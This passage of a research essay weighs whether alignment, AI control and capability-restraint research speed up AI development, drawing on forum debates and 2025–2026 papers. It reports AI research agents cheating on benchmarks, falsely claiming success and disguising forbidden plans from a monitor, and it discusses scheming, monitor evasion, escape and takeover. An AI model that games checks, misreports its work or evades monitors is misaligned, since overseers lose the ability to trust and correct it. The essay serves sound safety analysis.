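Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a different reason to think that alignment and usefulness are connected. If designers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he expects companies to have trouble making a profitable one, rather than lots of robots killing people's cats. His real example is GPT-3, which seemed to contain a good deal of basic medical knowledge that users had difficulty extracting. Safety failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to about $20 billion in direct costs, and more in cancelled orders.

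A system must be aligned to some degree to succeed commercially, so developers have their own reasons to align it. They are unlikely to release systems that are obviously misaligned, such as ones that openly defy them, though these could still get out of the laboratory by accident.

Practical alignment work can also lead to the release of AI systems. Carlsmith's main worry is that it may be much easier to build a system that behaves well enough in testing to be attractive than one that will keep behaving well in use. He imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than humans, which will design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about humans and would seize power if that brought them more food. During a pandemic, people would be under enormous pressure to use them, and whoever refused would fall behind. AI systems could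 be even harder to judge, because a system that could pursue its objective better after release has an incentive to seem safe beforehand.

Whether a training method improves safety depends on whether it makes systems safe or only changes how they behave in tests. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that developers build 100 systems, of which 20 are safe. Of the 80 unsafe ones, 70 misbehave in testing, so developers release the 20 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones. A new training method then makes 60 of the 70 pass the tests. If it has made those 60 safe, developers release 90 systems and still only 10 are unsafe. If it has changed only their behavior in tests, 70 of the 90 are unsafe. Developers see the same test results in both cases and, at first, earn the same money.

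Christiano's claim that usable alignment is a safety gain assumes something closer to the first case, while the critics fear the second. Current RLHF could produce some of each. It may almost eliminate a system's tendency to insult users without changing what the system would do if it could escape human control.

### A negative alignment tax

If alignment always made AI less capable, developers who invested in it would fall behind their competitors. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models, proposes looking for techniques that make a system more capable *because* they make it more aligned. Its main example is RLHF, which all the leading laboratories use, probably more because a company can't compete without it than because they fear extinction. The essay also cites o1, which improved on multi-step problems and did four times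 as well on a demanding test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

In the best imaginable case, a new technique would remove the risk of extinction and improve performance so much that everyone building advanced AI would have to adopt it, even without a law or treaty. *The case for a negative alignment tax* doesn't claim that such a technique exists, and warns against presenting ordinary capability gains as safety. It also reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% rejected the claim that alignment research should not be done if it has some chance of advancing capabilities, and respondents overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities. The survey is evidence of what people in the field believe, though many of them do this kind of work.

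Dung and Mai agree that commercial value explains why companies adopted RLHF, but adoption doesn't make a technique safe. In their analysis, the cheap techniques share almost all their ways of failing. The two techniques with the fewest ways of failing are expensive, and private laboratories are unlikely to pay for them. One is a proposed "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. The other is iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems and then trains those systems on the combined result. Shared ways of failing matter if developers hope to combine several safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail at once in one of ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but in one of ten cases when they always fail together.

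Commenters on *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputed the idea of a negative tax. One pointed out that raters in RLHF reward harmless answers as well as helpful ones. The commenter expected capability to rise further if raters rewarded only helpfulness, and noted that users already complain about refusals. The essay's defenders answered that RLHF inherently improves both alignment and capability, and that a finished assistant differs from a raw model in far more than its willingness to use rude words.

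Another commenter distinguished several things that people call the alignment tax. The average alignment project may make AI more useful, but the easiest safe version of transformative AI may still be harder to build than the easiest dangerous version. RLHF is evidence about the average project, but the risk of catastrophe depends on the gap in difficulty between those two versions. The essay's defenders accepted that a technique could make AI more useful without narrowing that gap.

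The bluntest critic replied that RLHF makes computers better at solving people's problems, as every advance in capability does. The critic said that people can use RLHF to train an AI moderator that removes spambots or to train more persuasive spambots, and that the spambots are probably easier. The critic argued that we should ask how RLHF affects society instead of treating alignment as a trait that a model has more or less of. Defenders replied that without such training, frontier models would explain to anyone how to make anthrax.

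That answer works, but it relies on the part of RLHF that trains the model to refuse some requests, such as help with anthrax. Refusing makes the model less useful to the user who asked, so the critic can't dismiss this training as a mere advance in capability. The commercial gain comes largely from training the model to be helpful, and there the critic's objection has some merit. RLHF as a whole can therefore have a negative alignment tax even though its clearest protection against misuse has a positive one.

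### Three different gains

"Usable alignment" can reduce everyday harms, give researchers something to study, or provide AI systems that help with alignment research, and the case for each is different.

The everyday harms that alignment reduces include insults and help for people who want to build bombs. People can value this without believing in AI takeover. But Dung and Mai cite the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which found that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. This reply also does little to answer the charge about speed, because critics who fear extinction already accept that RLHF makes chatbots nicer.

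Usable models have served as a test bed, roughly as Christiano hoped. Dung and Mai describe experiments in which standard alignment training failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and others in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated areas. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on coding tasks that can't be completed, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29%. Researchers can now measure failures that were speculative in 2017. This work requires access to capable models but not a mass market for them, so the safety gain doesn't by itself justify commercial release. Its value also depends on whether anyone finds remedies for these failures in time.

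The third gain, potentially the largest, is that alignment researchers can delegate more work to a program that follows instructions than to one that only continues text. If the program does that work well, alignment research could speed up along with everything else.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Until recently this was mostly a hope. By 2025 researchers had tools such as Petri, in which one AI system probes another for misaligned behaviour through simulated conversations. In 2026 several groups handed more of the research itself to AI systems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only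 a weaker model's supervision.

The most detailed experiment is reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). It covered ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to repair a small open model. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitor checked its code, the agent had about 30 minutes on one specialised chip to train the model. The agents shared their results and built on one another's methods, but they weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

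On each safety benchmark b, a standard test with a top score of 1, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed if it neglected one of them.

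For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the repaired models did better under Petri in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, and a human researcher cost $150.

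The humans couldn't test and revise the ideas they submitted, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates their success because some attempts score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

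A smaller trial came closer to what developers would need. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours and with only 2,400 examples, Sonnet raised the early version's Petri alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the early version had already received some training with alignment-relevant data. Sonnet was also optimising for a Petri audit, so the model it trained may differ more from the released version in ways the audit doesn't cover.

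The agents also cheated, and a monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these cases made it into the reported results, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

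The revised paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better. The agents have nothing to optimise when a fault has no benchmark, and nobody tested whether the repairs persist after extensive further training on other tasks. The experiment also provides little evidence about direct spillover, because it screened out methods that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but not methods that raised them.

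Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain why success on measurable faults might not extend to the rest of alignment research. Someone eventually has to judge whether the evidence shows that a new system is safe, but there are no clear criteria for that judgement, and humans may get it systematically wrong. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that humans miss. They may also make mistakes no human would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. If hundreds of studies come from copies of the same model, they can share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. These problems could all arise even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

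In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes, but in alignment the correction might come only after somebody has released a dangerous system. Chen and colleagues accept much of this, and they chose faults with benchmarks partly because research on those is safer to automate.

Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again, whereas alignment researchers have to infer from imperfect tests how a system will behave when the stakes are real. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that AI-led alignment could improve more slowly than capability for this reason. Usable AI may therefore help alignment research a great deal and still help capabilities research more, unless developers deliberately devote more of its work to alignment.

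## The claim that control research spills over less, and the objections

Control researchers try to ensure that safeguards like the monitor that caught those cheating agents are reliable even when an AI system is deliberately working against its developers. They also study how much access to give a system and when a person should review its work.

In the LessWrong thread *Mark Xu's Shortform* (2024), alignment researcher Mark Xu argued that many of his colleagues should switch to control. He compared AI developers to a hedge fund that worries about staff stealing its trading strategies. If the fund hired carefully and made the office pleasant, but let people take the strategies home on a USB stick, its rivals would think it foolish. In his view, the fund should check whether employees want to defect and make it difficult for them to do so.

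Xu's definition of control covers both safety and the ability to use misaligned systems for economically productive work, including more safety research. It therefore isn't obvious that control should spill over less than RLHF.

### A safeguard that few customers want

The argument that control research has low spillover rests on how people use AI today. RLHF changed the model itself in ways users noticed, whereas a monitor leaves the model's abilities unchanged. A monitor also costs money to run, slows work down, and sometimes blocks harmless actions. Customers already get useful work from models without strict monitoring, so few would pay much for better monitoring. If this is right, direct spillover from control is close to zero, and commercial and deployment spillover are small.

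The first of these claims may have an exception. *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2024) is a debate between Habryka, the critic of RLHF who runs LessWrong, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which proposed control as a research agenda. Habryka argued that developers who catch a system deceiving them, and train it to stop, may teach it to deceive better. Greenblatt doubted that this matters much, because developers can use what they catch to improve the monitor without changing the model. In any case, customers don't want a system that is skilled at deceiving its developer, so Habryka's worry is more about danger than about faster capabilities progress.

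In Xu's thread, Greenblatt also said he thought the marginal control research he is excited about was unlikely to be very economically useful, though he accepted that some control work would have some economic value. To show what the opposite view would require, he imagined control research bringing powerful AI forward by six months when it would otherwise be five years away. He guessed that if everyone who might do control research worked on capabilities instead, they might speed up progress by around 5%, and he argued that control research should have far less effect than that.

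If progress were 5% faster, five years of progress would take about four years and nine months, saving just under three months. To save six months, control research would have to speed progress up by 11%, more than twice what the same people could achieve by working directly on capabilities. If control research had a tenth of the effect of direct capabilities work (an invented figure), it would save about nine days.

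The 5% is a guess, and Greenblatt works in the field he is defending. The estimate also depends on his assumption that control researchers could speed AI up a great deal by accident only if capabilities researchers were overlooking a large and profitable opportunity, which he finds very hard to believe. But Habryka thinks something like this happened with RLHF, when a small group removed a bottleneck. If he is right, an estimate of RLHF's effect made in 2017 from the size of the team would have been far too low.

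Redwood Research believes that laboratories could control the first transformatively useful AI systems without fundamental research breakthroughs. If so, companies could build many of the safeguards themselves once they wanted to, and outside research would speed up deployment only by the time it saved those companies. This limits the spillover from control research. It also reduces the safety benefit, unless the companies would otherwise have started too late.

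### From control to commercial products

In Xu's thread, Habryka mainly objects to what people do once they take up control. He thinks control helps only if someone works out how to use controlled AI systems to bring about a global moratorium or to make unprecedented progress on the hard parts of alignment. Most people he sees starting on the subject address neither and mostly come up with "cool additional commercial applications of AI", which he expects to make matters worse.

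This is one person's impression, not based on a count, but the replies partly support it. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, said he was more optimistic about finding something useful for controlled AI systems to do. When another participant asked for a written account of what that would be, Greenblatt pointed to a high-level description, and Shlegeris said a fuller version still needed writing. Shlegeris also had no strong opinion on whether control was a better cause than preventing people from building catastrophically dangerous AI, and had seriously considered working on prevention.

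Redwood Research's *An overview of areas of control work* lists eight areas, including nearer-term applications. Their stated purpose is to practise control and speed up its later use. That is a good safety reason for such projects, but a safeguard that works on today's products may also help sell them, whatever its inventors intended.

In the dialogue with Greenblatt, Habryka says he expects control researchers to keep wanting stronger models. They want to get useful work out of AI systems, and more capable systems would give them better results and more evidence about scheming, where a system behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had similar reasons for building stronger language models. Habryka also expects developers to use controlled systems mainly for capabilities research, because it is easier to automate than alignment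 research.

Greenblatt accepted that this could make control work net negative, and he judges projects accordingly. Stopping a system from escaping doesn't obviously help anyone do capabilities research. Research that simply makes AI more useful does help, so he values it less than he otherwise would. He thinks better of research on getting good work out of systems that are trying to sabotage it, provided the methods don't also make cooperative systems more productive.

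### When control begins to speed up the race

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophical problems in alignment, objects that better control makes AI more useful and so speeds up the race. He told Xu that it also makes a pause harder to achieve, and he doubts the world would get much in return. The central problems of alignment are philosophically confusing, and people can't easily check an untrustworthy system's answers to them. So he expects developers to use each generation of AI to control the next, in an increasingly fragile arrangement. Dai has similar objections to alignment methods that work only on weaker systems, but he considers control worse, because solving easy alignment problems might at least teach researchers something about the hard ones.

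Greenblatt replied that people can do plenty of helpful alignment work without first resolving philosophical questions. He imagines using huge amounts of AI labour to produce systems that people could safely trust with big strategic decisions. He thinks experiments on that scale could perhaps cut the risk of failure to a quarter, even if they never gave anyone 95% confidence of success.

Greenblatt's concession on the economic point matters more than his 5%. He can imagine a world in which AI systems are clearly scheming and, by default, clearly unproductive. Control would then increase deployment, both by making the systems worth using and through risk compensation, people's tendency to take more risks when they feel protected. He thinks this might require the systems to make a mistake or have odd preferences, since a competent schemer would rather pass its tests.

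A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a company expects to earn V from running a model and to lose L through the model's misbehaviour. Control leaves only a fraction r of that loss and costs c. Since the company can always decline to run the model, its gain from having control available on these terms is

$$G = \max(0,\; V - rL - c) - \max(0,\; V - L)$$

As an invented example, let V be $100 million, and suppose control costs $5 million and prevents 90% of the loss. If the company trusts the model and expects to lose only $1 million, it will run the model either way, earning $99 million without control and $94.9 million with it. If the company catches the model sabotaging its work and expects to lose $150 million, it will shelve the model unless it has control, in which case it will run the model and make $80 million.

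The safeguard is the same in both cases, and only the company's opinion of the model has changed. Control research therefore spills over little while models seem trustworthy, but a great deal once they are visibly untrustworthy. RLHF was commercially valuable from the start because raw models obviously didn't follow instructions. Demand for control depends on the loss the company expects, so a model that schemes undetected creates little demand even though it is very dangerous.

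Real companies won't all change their minds on the same day, and some already pay for control. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* mentions a three-week exercise in which one employee from Redwood and one from METR, which evaluates AI systems, stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment. A company that runs such a system presumably expects some loss without it, but might well use its models even without the monitoring. A developer that stopped using its models and resumed because it had better safeguards would be better evidence of deployment spillover. This seems to have happened in 2026, when some pauses ended once monitoring was in place.

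The same issue came up in the comments on John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). One reader pointed out that if scheming visibly prevented early AI systems from being useful in research, solving this problem would increase the incentive to make smarter ones. Shlegeris answered that the objection applies to most alignment plans that don't include a pause, and that control isn't meant to be a complete plan. His answer is a fair defence of control compared with doing nothing, but it doesn't help someone who is choosing between kinds of safety research and needs to know which spills over least.

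Another reader suggested that control might still favour safety, because scheming systems would have more reason to sabotage safety research than capabilities research. Capabilities research also has clearer measures of success, which makes sabotage harder to hide, so preventing sabotage would help safety researchers most. The first reader wasn't convinced, since a smarter successor may threaten a scheming system as much as it threatens humans. If the system can't ensure that its successors share its aims, it might have reason to hold back capabilities instead.

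### Warning signs and the case for stopping

A model that visibly can't be trusted is also the best argument for a pause. Greenblatt himself raised a related objection while trying to work out what worried Dai. Control might prevent the early, survivable accidents that would otherwise persuade governments and companies to take costly action.

Greenblatt thinks it would be dangerous to rely on such accidents. Nobody knows whether the first serious failure will be a small warning or a full takeover, and power-seeking AI systems have a reason to avoid giving warnings. He also dislikes arguments for letting harm happen because good may come of it, particularly when the harm closely resembles the disaster everyone is trying to prevent. But he has some sympathy with researchers who choose not to work on misuse or on harms smaller than a takeover because of such arguments. He says AI companies should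 still make clear the risks they impose and try to reduce them at every scale.

Control can also produce warnings. In the 2024 dialogue, Habryka summarised the aims of control as getting useful work out of AI systems and learning from any failures, and Greenblatt agreed. On this account, a large part of the work is catching systems that turn against their developers and using each case to improve the technology and society's response. A monitor may therefore catch an attempt to subvert the developers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

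But when a monitor catches an incident inside a company, the company decides whether to publish it, and outsiders may be less alarmed by a failed attempt than by a public accident. The company also has a commercial reason to treat the incident as proof that its safeguards work. So the objection is strongest where developers can keep such incidents private, and a duty to report them would make it much weaker.

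Control might also create the false sense of security that Guest and colleagues describe, if developers expect it to keep working on much stronger systems. Greenblatt finds this scenario strange, because developers would have to take scheming seriously enough to guard against it, then ignore fairly obvious signs that their safeguards were about to fail. He agrees that companies may use control as an excuse for building stronger systems, but thinks they would otherwise have found another excuse. He was more worried in the earlier dialogue, where he said he was pretty scared of a laboratory that confuses control with alignment. Unlike an aligned system, a controlled one is safe only because people remain vigilant.

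His remedy is to put more effort into testing safeguards than into inventing them, so that outsiders can easily point out when they stop working. This only helps if someone asks to see the tests. Shlegeris said in Xu's thread that he regretted focusing so heavily on methods that would support a clear and cautious argument for safety, because companies probably won't make such arguments before they deploy. That is bad for safety, but it also suggests less deployment spillover, since a company that would release a model without such an argument doesn't need control researchers to supply one.

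Dai claims that control makes a pause harder. Greenblatt thinks control could gain time by making it less costly for developers to stall and by making the risks better understood. Presumably a developer with useful, controlled systems gives up less if it doesn't build a smarter one. He concedes that a pause close to the dangerous level would cost more and involve more competitors than a pause today. But it might also be much easier to argue for, and he thinks researchers would learn more from a year spent with very powerful systems. Dai worries that by then too many people will be making money from those systems to allow a pause.

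### How much effort control deserves

Low spillover matters little if control does little for safety. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that control addresses only a small part of the risk, because control researchers concentrate on deliberate scheming by early transformative AI, which he expects to be roughly as capable as humans. He expects most of the danger to come later, from superintelligence. In the story he considers most typical, early systems don't scheme. They produce plausible but mistaken alignment research, or "slop", and a company relies on it to build a system it can't handle. Wentworth hears many researchers put the chance of doom between 2% and 20%, because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for successful scheming by early AI, but thinks it leaves out most of the risk.

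Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total risk is 60%, of which 10 percentage points come from early scheming. Control research that halved the risk from early scheming would remove 5 points. Alignment research that reduced the rest by a tenth would also remove 5 points. The better choice depends on which reduction is easier to achieve and how much each kind of research speeds up AI.

Shlegeris accepts that Wentworth describes the main limitations of control, but doesn't think they justify giving it less than about 20% of safety research effort. To him, preventing early systems from escaping or sabotaging research seems robustly good, and escaped systems might also push developers into building a superintelligence they can't control. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had traced their disagreement to how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix, but hadn't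 fully debated it.

In Xu's thread, Wentworth accused him of favouring work that contributes a little over work on the real bottleneck. Xu replied that researchers should go wherever an extra person reduces risk most, even if a bigger problem exists elsewhere, and that nobody can reliably say in advance where the bottlenecks will be. By this rule, people should move from alignment to control until one more researcher would do equal good in either. His naive guess for that point was about 50/50 among readers of his post. Greenblatt suggested that control research that doesn't look inside the model should make up about 20% of all safety work, and perhaps 30% at AI companies. Rohin Shah of DeepMind liked control and wanted more of it, but thought Xu's recommendation too strong, and objected to dividing research topics into alignment and control when most serve both purposes.

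A 2026 LessWrong post argues for putting about eight times as much effort into alignment as into control. It focuses on the range of AI systems that could take over without control research but not with it. On an invented scale, if a system needs 200 points of intelligence to defeat ordinary safeguards, a good deal of control work might raise this to 225. Each further gain requires restraining a more intelligent system, whereas alignment researchers have to deal only with algorithms and data. The author therefore expects alignment to keep working for longer as capabilities grow. Some commenters replied that control also matters well below that range, because it can stop weaker systems from sabotaging research or preparing a later escape.

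The author estimates that 20–25% of technical safety researchers work on alignment and 5–6% on control, a ratio of about four to one. The author counts a unit of control work as about a quarter as valuable as a unit of alignment work, then doubles its value because fewer people do it. By this estimate, control work is still only half as valuable, so the author wants the ratio to double to eight to one.

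This calculation leaves out spillover. On the author's figures, if control had no spillover, alignment's spillover would have to cancel half of alignment's benefit before an extra researcher did equal good in either field. Christiano thinks RLHF lost a few days, so he would consider a reduction of half far too large, while Habryka might not.

A commenter on the 2026 post made the related argument that outsiders who work on near-term alignment add less than the calculation implies, since AI companies already do this work, partly because it helps them compete. The commenter preferred a ratio of three or four to one, and the author agreed that the estimate hadn't allowed for this. Alignment research is likely to spill over because it has commercial value, but that value also makes it likely that somebody else would have done the work. This reduces both the safety an outside researcher adds and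 the acceleration they cause.

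## Research on limiting capabilities and slowing development

Restraint research should be less likely to speed up AI development than alignment or control research, since its goal is to make AI systems less capable or to delay more capable ones. But removing a dangerous ability from a model can make the model easier to release. An industry-wide slowdown also has to let alignment research continue, whose results may advance capabilities.

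### Capability control as a goal of its own

Developers limit what their models will do mostly through alignment training. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this "capability control" should be a separate goal. They define it as setting limits on a model's behaviour that hold even when someone tries to get round them. Alignment depends on context, because a request can be reasonable in a classroom and illegal elsewhere. Users exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control would rule out some things in every context, such as detailed guidance on making a human pathogen deadlier.

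Developers can impose such limits at three layers. The data layer determines what the model learns from. The learning layer changes the model itself, either by training it to refuse or by *unlearning*, which tries to erase knowledge. The system layer adds filters on the finished model's inputs and outputs, and rules about which tools it may use. Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to use all three because each fails in a different way. Filtering the training data misses some of the relevant material, and further training can reverse changes to the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the system's filters.

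The layers in this scheme don't correspond to the division between goal alignment, control and restraint. RLHF appears in the learning layer because it can teach a model to refuse, and the system layer consists largely of control methods. Refusal training only suppresses an ability, so a determined user may still recover it. Data filtering, and unlearning when it works, aim to remove the ability altogether.

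Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that capability control, rather than alignment proper, causes most of the performance loss in the alignment tax. They point to over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests. If they are right, goal alignment brings most of the commercial benefit of this training, and restraint would have less spillover, both direct and commercial. But they admit that the two are hard to separate in current training, and the conjecture doesn't fit InstructGPT very well, since that model got worse at things OpenAI wasn't trying to restrict.

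### Narrow systems and filtered data

The most thorough way to limit a system is to make it narrow from the start. Developers choose the abilities they want and collect data only for those, as they did for programs that play games or predict how proteins fold. But nobody can list in advance everything a general assistant should be able to do, so this approach suits specialised tools better than chatbots.

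Developers who filter training data collect as much text as they can and then remove the dangerous part. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. Since experiments with truly dangerous information would be risky, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge in the same area.

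The strong filter discarded any document that contained two or more terms from a list of suspicious terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version sent the documents flagged in the final stage to a small classifier, which kept many harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

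The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used harder versions. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps, but the models still substantially resisted relearning it. Safeguards that other researchers had added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles was enough to break some of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

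This is a large improvement, but the barrier is still modest. An attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the creators of the WMDP tests and datasets reported spending over $200,000 on them. The filtered models also did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with a search engine may therefore use information it never learned, though its user could have found the same information directly.

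### The costs of filtering and unlearning

Discarding whole documents also discards harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. For the largest model, token filtering had the same effect on medical text as cutting the training compute by a factor of about 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering whole documents. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other sciences.

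Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method. More recently, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with updates during training that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with a billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

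The side effects may be larger than tests show. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that researchers often check for damage with a broad exam in which few questions are close to the forbidden subject. An unlearning method could ruin a model's knowledge of ordinary microbiology and barely change its overall score. O'Brien's team tested school and college biology separately, which makes their result more convincing, but they warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

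Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of danger. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Earlier experiments found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. So filtering isn't a substitute for goal alignment, because a model that can't explain how to modify a virus could still pursue the wrong objective.

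### Does removing a danger make release easier?

These methods have little direct spillover because they remove abilities. Deployment spillover is more likely, because filtering leaves a model's general ability almost intact, and a developer might then release a general model that it would otherwise have withheld.

Some researchers argue that limiting specific capabilities can help developers release models they might otherwise withhold. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) says that developers whose models have both helpful and harmful uses now face an all-or-nothing choice between releasing them and withholding them. Its method produces several versions of a model, with different sensitive abilities, from a single training run. Vetted scientists could use a version with advanced virology knowledge while everyone else used one without it. In experiments with models of up to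 5 billion parameters, the versions closely matched models trained separately on filtered data.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which training concentrates knowledge of a subject in a part of the model that developers can delete. Even the full version had a 30% compute penalty in biology, meaning it learned the subject less efficiently than an ordinary model. That would make the vetted version somewhat less attractive, but the effect on general knowledge was negligible.

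Some released models have already been trained on filtered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the safeguard of choice for AI models in biology. The developers of Evo 2, which works with genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus out of its training data. The developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. These releases are consistent with filtering having made release acceptable, but they don't show that the developers would have held the models back without it.

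Whether filtering accelerates anything depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If it would have published its model anyway, filtering makes the release slightly less capable and much safer. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers are publishing model weights at an increasing rate, and that these models tend to trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. This suggests that many open models would otherwise be released unfiltered. Deployment spillover is more plausible for a cautious company with a model near the frontier, because that company might have withheld the model without filtering.

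### Limited capability at the frontier

Carlsmith's older objection is that scaling will soon make limits on capability obsolete. Data filtering withstands this objection better than one might expect. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. However, the extra training needed to restore the filtered knowledge shrank as a share of the original training, and their largest model was tiny by commercial standards.

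A more capable model may also work out what its developers removed. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that large models might reconstruct dangerous knowledge by combining harmless facts. Image generators do something similar. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that a model trained on 1.5 million web images, filtered to remove unsafe ones, still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time in tests. The evidence suggested that the model was combining safe elements rather than drawing on images the filter had missed. Further training on only safe images made the problem worse. Combining shapes in a picture is probably easier than rediscovering a laboratory technique, so this is only weak evidence about weapons knowledge.

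The objection is strongest for the abilities that would let an AI system take power, such as planning, persuasion and programming. These don't come from a small set of documents that a filter could remove. They are also much of what customers pay for, so a developer would give up most of its product by removing them, but very little by removing knowledge of pathogens.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, accepts this drawback. He wants developers to stop building systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and to build "tool AI" instead. In the 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith agrees that narrower or less autonomous systems could provide many of the same benefits, but expects the trade-offs to be worse than Aguirre hopes. He regards tool AI as a transitional stage. A permanent ban on more general systems would need permanent enforcement, and permanently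 giving up the benefits of superintelligence could itself be a catastrophe.

### Slowing down alone or together

If developers won't limit their best systems one at a time, the alternative is to slow development as a whole. Carlsmith describes two ways for a single company or country to do this. It can "burn a lead", using an advantage over its rivals to spend more time on safety, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. A company can drop out without anyone else's agreement and still publish safety research.

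But a country that pauses alone gains only as much time as its lead over its competitors. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

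Collective restraint is not necessarily the prisoner's dilemma it is often thought to be, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a counterexample from Carlsmith, a country that rushes alone to superintelligence faces a 50% chance of human extinction, and the chance falls to 10% if neither side rushes. Suppose the country values a world it dominates at 1, a shared world at 0.6 and extinction at 0 (these values are added for illustration). Rushing alone is worth 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, so the country should hold back if its rival does. It may still want to rush if it expects its rival to, so mutual restraint depends a good deal on trust.

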